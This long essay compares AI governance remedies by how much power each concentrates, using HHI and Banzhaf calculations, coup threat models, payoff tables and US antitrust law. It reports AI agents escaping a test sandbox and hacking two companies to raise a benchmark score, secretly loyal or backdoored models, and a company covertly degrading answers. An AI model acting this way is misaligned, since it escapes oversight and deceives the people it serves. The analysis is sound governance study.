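# Comparing AI governance remedies by how much power each concentrates, and in whom

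## The four remedies and how to measure who holds power

AI governance means shaping the laws, institutions and norms that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, lists proposals that range from development pauses and developer licences to safety practices inside laboratories and new international bodies. Most of them respond to a race among the frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. In *Edition 15* of an industry newsletter, published in October 2026, the analyst Nick Patience (2026) described Muse Wonder as Meta's first model at the frontier, alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Keeping up is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according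 to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

A company in such a race has reason to worry that it will lose customers to a rival if it spends extra months on safety testing. Many people therefore look for a remedy outside the individual company, and every remedy they propose gives someone new authority. Someone has to maintain the agreement, issue the licences, run the public fund or write the rules of the market. People disagree about whether this transfer of power should decide the choice among remedies, but they can't settle that without first knowing how large the transfer is and who receives it.

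### The remedies

Company coordination means agreements among competing AI developers on safety practices or, more contentiously, on the speed of development. One existing example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Coordination gives power to the companies acting together, because customers and newcomers cannot easily avoid a rule that all the leading developers follow.

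State regulation means binding public rules on AI developers, including compulsory testing, licensing and the power to block a release. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that does not comply. Officials hold this new authority and can use it without owning any chips.

Redistribution moves income or ownership from those who profit from AI to the wider public. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) lists several forms it could take, including an AI dividend, payments from a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits and a universal basic income. The paper uses Singapore and Abu Dhabi as models of governments that can collect such gains as investors as well as through taxes. Whoever manages the fund or sets the terms of payment gains power, and that may not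 be the public that receives the money.

Market design sets the rules of a market so that buying, selling and competing achieve a public aim, in this case safer AI. For example, a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and ties it to audits against a safety standard, AIUC-1. If customers came to insist on this insurance, the people who write the standard would decide which products could be sold.

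These remedies can work against each other. In Nayebi's model, opening a concentrated AI market to competitors may make it fairer and more resilient, but it also shrinks the profits from which the state could pay a dividend.

### What counts as power

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. For comparing institutions, it is more useful to define power slightly more narrowly, as the ability to decide what others may do or get, whether through ownership, law, force, or control of something they need. This definition excludes good luck and general prestige, and focuses on a particular decision that somebody makes and somebody else might overrule.

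Market power is the most familiar kind. A company has it when its customers cannot go elsewhere, which lets it set the price or the terms. It can also refuse to supply, which economists call foreclosure when the aim is to keep an input from a rival. For AI, refusal may matter more than price. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, gives the example of gallium. The metal makes up so little of a chip's cost that doubling its price would hardly change the total, but nobody can make the chip without it. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

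The gallium ban was also an exercise of legal authority, the power to permit or block. A licensing office has this power over an industry in which it has no stake. Force is the power of armies and police, which AI could extend through automated surveillance and weapons. Control of information includes influence over what the public knows and believes. A narrower form matters a good deal for safety, because a regulator that depends on a developer for test results sees only the dangers the developer reports.

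An actor can use one kind of power to gain another. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm that dominates its market can afford political influence and has good reason to seek it, because that influence can protect its dominance.

Concentration of power is the degree to which a few people or bodies hold such abilities and others cannot check or replace them. The second half of that definition matters as much as the first. An elected government has more legal authority than any company, yet courts can overrule it and voters can dismiss it. The same five questions therefore apply to each remedy:

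1. Who gains power?
2. Of what kind is it?
3. How much is it, compared with doing nothing?
4. Who can check it?
5. Can it be undone?

The last question is harder for AI than for most technologies. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed generals and senior officials, and company leaders have needed boards and executives, any of whom could desert or rebel. Workers and soldiers could also withhold their labour. If AI systems do all these people's work, a leader no longer needs their consent, and an arrangement that looked reversible at first may become irreversible.

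### Two ways to put a number on it

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent,

$$40^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 + 10^2 = 1{,}600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3{,}000.$$

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. The leader has four times the share of the smallest firm but adds sixteen times as much to the index. A market with only one firm scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about three and a third for this market.

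The merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800, equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms. A score above that threshold is a reason to suspect a merger but does not prove harm. Akimitsu notes economist Carl Shapiro's standard warning that a high score may only mean that efficient firms have won customers, and that any score depends on how the analyst defines the market.

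A more important limitation here is that the HHI measures shares, and a share of something is not the same as influence over it. The Banzhaf index measures influence by counting how often a voter is decisive, meaning that a group of voters wins with that voter and loses without them.

Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes, and a motion needs 51 percent. The groups that can win are A with B, A with C, and all three together. In each two-member group, both members are decisive because neither can carry the motion alone. When all three vote together, only A is decisive, because the motion would still pass if either B or C left. Of these five decisive positions, A has three and B and C have one each. Their powers are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so B has the same power as C despite holding 49 times as many votes.

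Now suppose B sells 1% of the shares to A, so that the holdings become 51, 48 and 1. A can pass anything alone and the other two cannot change any outcome, so the powers are 1, 0 and 0. The sale raises the HHI of the shareholdings from 4,902 to 4,906.

This can happen in real institutions. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published the index in 1965 in an attack on weighted voting, and a leading example was the governing board of Nassau County, New York. Its six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass any motion. The other three had a sixth of the votes between them but could never affect a result.

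So shares of wealth or votes do not measure shares of power. A household that receives an AI dividend becomes richer without gaining any say over what the AI companies do. A licensing official may own nothing and still be able to stop a product that cost billions. The Banzhaf index treats every alliance as equally likely, though in practice some shareholders always vote together. It also applies only where people vote. No comparable formula exists for a licence, a contract or a supply of chips, so the power these give has to be assessed with the questions about checks and reversal.

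### How concentrated the industry is in 2026

The third question, how much power a remedy adds compared with doing nothing, needs a baseline, and for AI models the baseline depends heavily on what one counts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships among organisations and finds the equivalent of 360 for models, on the scale that ends at 10,000. The paper acknowledges that weighting by revenue would probably give a higher score. Akimitsu reports about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, and about 1,150 for usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices in the market for model services, reports 2,086 for early 2026, down from 4,558 three years before, as OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. It calls the result "moderately concentrated", which is correct under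 the old American threshold of 2,500 but not under the present one.

The highest of these figures is probably the best guide to market power. A count of relationships is a poor measure of how much business passes through them, and people who use a routing service are the ones most willing to switch between models. Even so, competition among model providers has increased since 2023. Revenue is less spread out. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

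Market concentration differs further down the supply chain. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of market shares in cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity, or compute, that five leading developers use. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The table's HHI values for memory, packaging and lithography are Akimitsu's own, and the others are calculated from the published shares using the arithmetic above.

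| Market | Largest shares | HHI | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 1,350 | Haranas |
| Compute used by five frontier developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | about 2,220 | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, 2025 | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
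| Contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% | about 5,350 | TrendForce |
| AI chips by value, first quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 83% | at least 6,889 | Stead and Hobbs |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | TSMC 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips, 2025 | ASML 100% | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |

The compute figure overstates concentration because it counts only the five developers and leaves out all others, including Chinese ones. Epoch's estimates also have wide margins of error. Google DeepMind could have the equivalent of anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

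Cloud computing scores below the American threshold even though three companies hold 61 percent of the market. That score understates their power over AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. SpaceX, which acquired the developer xAI, also rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

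Ownership of the chips is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure because it would leave less than 5 percent for Meta and Oracle combined. Much of this compute still goes to uses outside the top AI laboratories, such as advertising and ordinary cloud customers, but Epoch AI expects that the laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

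The nationality of developers matters as well as their ownership. Akimitsu's index for frontier models, on provisional figures for 2026, is near 500 when developers are counted separately and 5,539 when they are grouped by country, because almost all the developers are American or Chinese. Those two governments therefore have jurisdiction over nearly every company a remedy would have to bind. The main bottlenecks in the chip supply are TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Akimitsu concludes that American antitrust law cannot reach them, which leaves export controls and subsidies for domestic industry.

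## The case for judging AI policy by the power it concentrates

Some people would choose among remedies largely by the answers to the five questions. They would reject a remedy that made AI safer if it created authority that nobody could check or revoke, and they would accept a less effective one that left power spread out. Critics object that this gives too little weight to the catastrophes a strong central authority might prevent. But the view rests on a specific argument about how AI affects power, and it has supporters who disagree with each other about almost everything else in AI.

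### Why rulers need other people

Leaders have always depended on generals and executives, as Stead and Hobbs point out, but also on far larger numbers of ordinary workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to keep running, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. When enough workers refuse, a project can stop. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it.

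Even a small coup can succeed only if the rest of the army does not step in. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other soldiers may hold back because they fear bloodshed, are confused about what is happening or believe the plotters have popular support. Rulers need other people to go along with them, but those people need not approve of what they are helping to do, or even know what it is. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers, for example, did not know what they were building.

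The argument then holds that AI could do these people's work, and that it would need to replace only those whose refusal could stop a leader. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, so engineers may be losing the leverage they had at Google in 2018. He also expects that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

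Once a leader can do without these people, their refusal no longer limits what the leader can do, even if no law has changed. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because they then work more productively and pay more tax. If AI companies came to supply most of the state's revenue, the government would lose that reason, even if elections continued.

The result could also be very hard to reverse. Concentrated power has broken up in the past because people rebelled, dictators died or foreign rivals intervened. Hadshar argues that AI could prevent all three from ending it. People would have no labour to withhold and no force to match an automated army. A government run by AI systems could go on pursuing a dead ruler's aims, and if one state came to dominate the world, it would have no rivals.

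A society can still centralise power later if it has spread it too widely, but it may never get the chance to undo too much centralisation. This is a reason to favour dispersal even for someone who thinks a central authority would probably behave well.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that automating an army removes the check, because whoever builds the army could also build in a capacity to refuse. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislation as well as to commanders, perhaps with a legal panel holding an off switch. Machines might then refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers have. But whoever trains the machines could retrain them, so the check would depend on who controls the training.

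### What a seizure of power would take

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar apply this reasoning to the overthrow of governments and name three risk factors.

One risk is AI that is loyal to a leader instead of to the law. A head of state with military systems that followed only his or her orders could stage a coup without needing any officer to agree.

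Another risk is secret loyalty. An executive or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving a particular person or group. Because developers use AI to help build its successors, the model could pass this loyalty on to later models used in ministries and armies. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though Hadshar's article describes these as basic and easy to detect.

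The remaining factor is exclusive access. If a few people had a model much stronger than anyone else's, they could use it to plan, hack and persuade more effectively than their opponents. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them.

Exclusive access bears most directly on the choice of remedy because safety rules can create it. When a government blocks the release of a dangerous model, the company's staff still have access to it, and some officials may too. The 80,000 Hours article accepts that wide release is sometimes unsafe. In those cases, it suggests giving access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and outside auditors, so that no group has it alone.

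A hypothetical scenario in the article shows how a protective measure could go wrong. The US government, afraid of losing to China, merges all American AI development into one project under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, and over several years those advisers nudge every major decision in the company's favour. If the company's three members always vote together and five votes pass a motion, the company has about 45 percent of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, and each of the other six members has about 9 percent. That figure leaves out the company's influence over what the other members know when they vote.

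The article treats seizing institutions as one of three routes to extreme concentration of power. Another is interfering with what people know, as in the scenario. The third is wealth, and companies are still very far from extreme concentration by that route. Walmart's revenue, the largest of any company, equals about 0.6 percent of world output. The combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 equals about 0.1 percent. However, around half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and AI companies could collect a large part of that if their systems did the work. To outgrow everyone else put together, one country or company would need to start with more than half of world output, give up much of its trade and stop its technology from leaking.

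Hadshar calls the economic routes "quite speculative" and notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. The coup report and the 80,000 Hours article also share an author, so their agreement should not count as independent support. Both describe mechanisms that could work, but don't show how likely those mechanisms are. The mechanisms are still useful for comparing remedies, because a remedy may hinder some and help others. Closer government oversight, for example, might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

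### The same worry without superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of the forecasts behind the coup argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They worry less about machines escaping control than about people using AI to exploit others. Yet they too oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that restrict who may have powerful AI. Their examples include licences to build models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

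Narayanan and Kapoor object that restriction makes society brittle. If most applications run on a few models, a flaw in one model exposes all the applications built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at a few companies would have enough access to look for such flaws. And if a model leaked, or training became cheap, a society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into resilience, which means preparing to withstand harm wherever it comes from. They also want several regulators instead of one, ideally competing with each other.

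*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by the same authors and also for the Knight Institute, extends the argument to state power. Nuclear controls have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI, the paper argues, has no equivalent physical bottleneck, so a government that wanted to maintain restrictions would have to keep extending them, from open-weight models to paid access and then perhaps to the publication of research. The paper seems to overstate this for training new frontier models, since ASML has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its argument is stronger for models that already exist, because chip controls cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

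Their historical examples only partly support the fear that such powers become permanent. The essay says Americans accepted the expansion of FBI surveillance that followed terrorist attacks with dynamite. But the American government also once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back those restrictions, which shows that emergency powers can be undone, at least when the courts are independent.

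Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes superintelligence more seriously but is just as wary of central control. His *d/acc* (2025) proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air filters, vaccines with open designs and secure software. He argues that where attack is easier than defence, people will eventually submit to a protector, who may then stay in power for good.

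Buterin also argues that "the center is often itself the source of risk". One of his examples is Covid. The World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and government-funded research may have started the pandemic, although its origin is disputed. He thinks the most likely culprits in an AI catastrophe are militaries, which governments would by default exempt from their own safety rules.

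Even so, Buterin would accept a global brake on AI if weaker measures such as legal liability proved insufficient. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that shut them down unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep a favoured company running while stopping its rivals. But because all three signatures are necessary, each body would have the power to stop the whole industry by withholding its own.

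Both critics of the AI industry and people inside it have reached similar positions. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that has long criticised large technology companies, made their power the subject of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) describes an Anthropic policy under which the company could secretly worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski thinks the deeper fault was that the company assumed the decision was its own to make, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, with enough computing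 power to work near the frontier.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He doubts that a temporary concentration of power could lead to a decentralised future, and compares the idea to revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. Amodei, whose own company would need checking, worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cites the East India Company as a business that took on the functions of a state.

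The concern about concentrated power applies whether AI soon surpasses people, because power could become permanent, or develops slowly, because restricting AI would weaken competition and leave society exposed. But people who share this concern can still want opposite policies. Amodei wants democracies to deny advanced chips to hostile states so that autocracies do not gain the upper hand. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chip controls as a modest intervention but doubt that they can keep dangerous capabilities scarce for more than a few months.

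### Madison, Pettit and a fourth actor

Much of this thinking predates computers. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison defended the American constitution's division of government into branches, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch would have the legal means to resist the others, and its members would have a personal motive to do so because their standing depended on the powers of their office. The system was supposed to work even if the people running it were no better than average.

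The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power for a different reason. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* raises the idea that well-meaning AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak objects on similar grounds that this looks close to a benevolent dictatorship.

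In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) extend Madison's scheme to AI itself. They count four actors in society: People, the State, Enterprises and certain advanced AI systems, the "gorilla" they say policymakers ignore. They argue that software which screens job applicants, approves loans and selects the news already exercises power much as institutions do. They do not argue that these systems are conscious or deserve rights. They trace how five kinds of power move among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over how people interpret it), authoritative and physical.

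Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think existing law overlooks much of this because it treats AI as something familiar, such as a product or a platform. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies many systems by their use, which in their view draws attention away from who controls the underlying models. They would replace a single chain of command with several overlapping centres of authority, modelled on American federalism, and let the four actors check one another.

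Madison's branches had separate interests, since a senator and a president have different careers to protect. An AI system may not have interests separate from those of the company that trains it and can retrain it. If the system is secretly loyal to the company, counting the two as separate actors makes power look more dispersed than it is. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it doesn't directly address Chinese developers.

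### Three different objections to concentrated power

These writers often combine the claims that concentrated power is bad in itself, that it makes errors harder to correct, and that it makes it easier for someone to seize control. Each claim needs a different test. Suppose a public agency can block the release of dangerous models but must publish its reasons and can lose in court.

If concentration is bad in itself, as Pettit's argument implies, a remedy should be judged by whether the people under a power can contest it. The agency might pass this test, because people can challenge its decisions. An AI dividend, however generous, would fail if its recipients had no say over its terms, because they would be at the mercy of whoever set them. Some philosophers disagree. Hadshar notes that they value political power only for what it prevents, such as tyranny, and they would not object to a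 ruler who could be relied on to keep everyone well off for ever. Anyone who accepts Pettit's argument still has to decide how much safety to give up for the freedom to contest power.

The claim about errors underlies Konwinski's statement that "safety is error correction" and much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. It supports remedies that let several people test the same model independently and that make a bad rule easy to change. By this standard, the agency would do well if outside researchers could examine the models and publish their disagreements with it. Adding more agencies would achieve little if they all relied on the developer's own test results, because they would all make the same mistake. The claim can also sometimes justify strong authority. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a power to delay its release may be the only way to keep an error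 correctable.

If the worry is a seizure of power, an agency's right to block a model's release matters less than its access to unreleased models. An official who can use a model that nobody else has, or alter the systems that an army runs on, is more dangerous than one who can only block releases. So a small military office could be a greater danger than a public fund worth trillions of dollars. The best remedies would be to audit models for hidden loyalties, divide control over automated weapons, and prevent any one group from having sole access to the strongest AI.

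The claims can therefore support opposite conclusions about the same policy. Tighter security at AI companies slows the spread of knowledge and can shut out independent researchers who might find mistakes. But Hadshar expects it to reduce the concentration of power overall, because insiders would find it harder to plant a secret loyalty in the company's models or misuse them.

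## Agreements among AI companies to slow down or share safety rules

Agreements among AI companies could begin sooner than any of the other remedies. AI developers know more about their own models than anyone else, and they could change how they work within weeks, while a new law or public fund may take years.

### Why a promise to slow down is not enough

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each choose whether to speed up or to slow down and do more safety work. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative.

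| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or speed up, and each scores the possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too, or 4 by speeding up and taking B's customers. If B speeds up, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by speeding up too. A therefore does better by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

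A promise doesn't change these numbers. Even if A believes B's promise, A can still get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own, and B can work that out. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. None could be confident that the others would follow, as the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

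Now suppose the companies sign a contract under which anyone who speeds up pays a fine of 2. Speeding up while the other slows down is then worth only 2, less than the 3 from slowing down. If B breaks the contract, A still does better by keeping to it and getting 0 than by speeding up and getting −1. Slowing down has become the better choice in both cases. But the fine works only if someone notices the breach. If the fine is $F$ and a breach comes to light with probability $q$, a company will keep to the contract when

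$$qF > 1,$$

because speeding up gains it exactly 1 whatever the other does. With a fine of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all breaches.

Companies that deal with each other for years might keep an agreement without a fine. A company that cheated would gain 1 once, then lose 2 in every later period because its rival had stopped cooperating. The threat of losing that cooperation weakens if AI systems start to build their own successors, since a lead of a few months might then grow until no rival could retaliate.

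The companies may also care more about safety than the table implies. Felstead quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that means this would rather slow down with its rival than beat it, so its 4 should be lower than its 3. It would need proof that the rival had slowed down, but neither side would need a fine. But a company that planned to cheat would have good reason to say the same thing.

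### From the July letter to the White House Accord

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a leading advocate of faster development. Axios reported that after the breach he said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

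A week later, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

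The signatories wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is the problem in the payoff table. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

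On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for a slowdown now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the OpenAI breach, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

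Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give an outside team much the same access as its own employees have. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of antitrust law.
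3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators would raise $q$, the chance of catching a breach. Anthropic committed to embedding them without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to make the other companies do the same.

The third step may be the hardest. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use a threat to encourage a mutual deal. But an American slowdown might have some effect in China even without a deal. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced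 technology to steal.

Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

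On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
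2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they did not agree to slow down. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty, so the fine in the payoff table stays at zero, though a company caught breaking a public commitment might lose customers.

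The Accord could still help if auditors uncovered problems that companies wanted to fix anyway. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) observed in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Without a definition, a company cannot tell whether its rivals, or even the company itself, are keeping an agreement.

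### What American competition law allows

The same payoff table could also describe a price cartel, with "slow down" replaced by "keep prices high" and "speed up" by "undercut the other company". The public gains when a cartel breaks down, so competition law is designed to keep companies in the dilemma. Judges may have trouble telling a safety agreement from a cartel because the two can take the same form.

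Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. A joint pause is an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well see it as a limit on output.

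Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and that judges could not make an exception for the engineers' profession.

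Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient with agreements among AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But the same is true of people who drive over a badly designed bridge, so AI companies would have to defend their agreements mainly by pointing to the scale of the danger.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they meet set safety thresholds. The table compares versions of this scheme with other arrangements that Felstead discusses there and in an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

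| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A company decides for itself to pause | Little, because it has made no agreement |
| Companies share safety research, test methods and reports of incidents | Often defensible, but the details matter |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
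| Companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court might find the agreement illegal per se |
| A law requires every developer to stop at a set threshold | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The commitment, inspection and penalties that make slowing down worthwhile for the companies are therefore also evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies that lose a private antitrust case have to pay three times the damage they caused. In the payoff table, both companies would be better off racing than slowing down together if the expected legal cost were more than 2 for each.

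AI companies have several legal ways to cooperate on safety work that does not limit output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a joint pause. A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which explains how the department would view a proposed arrangement. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law, but it is uncertain whether that law covers AI safety research.

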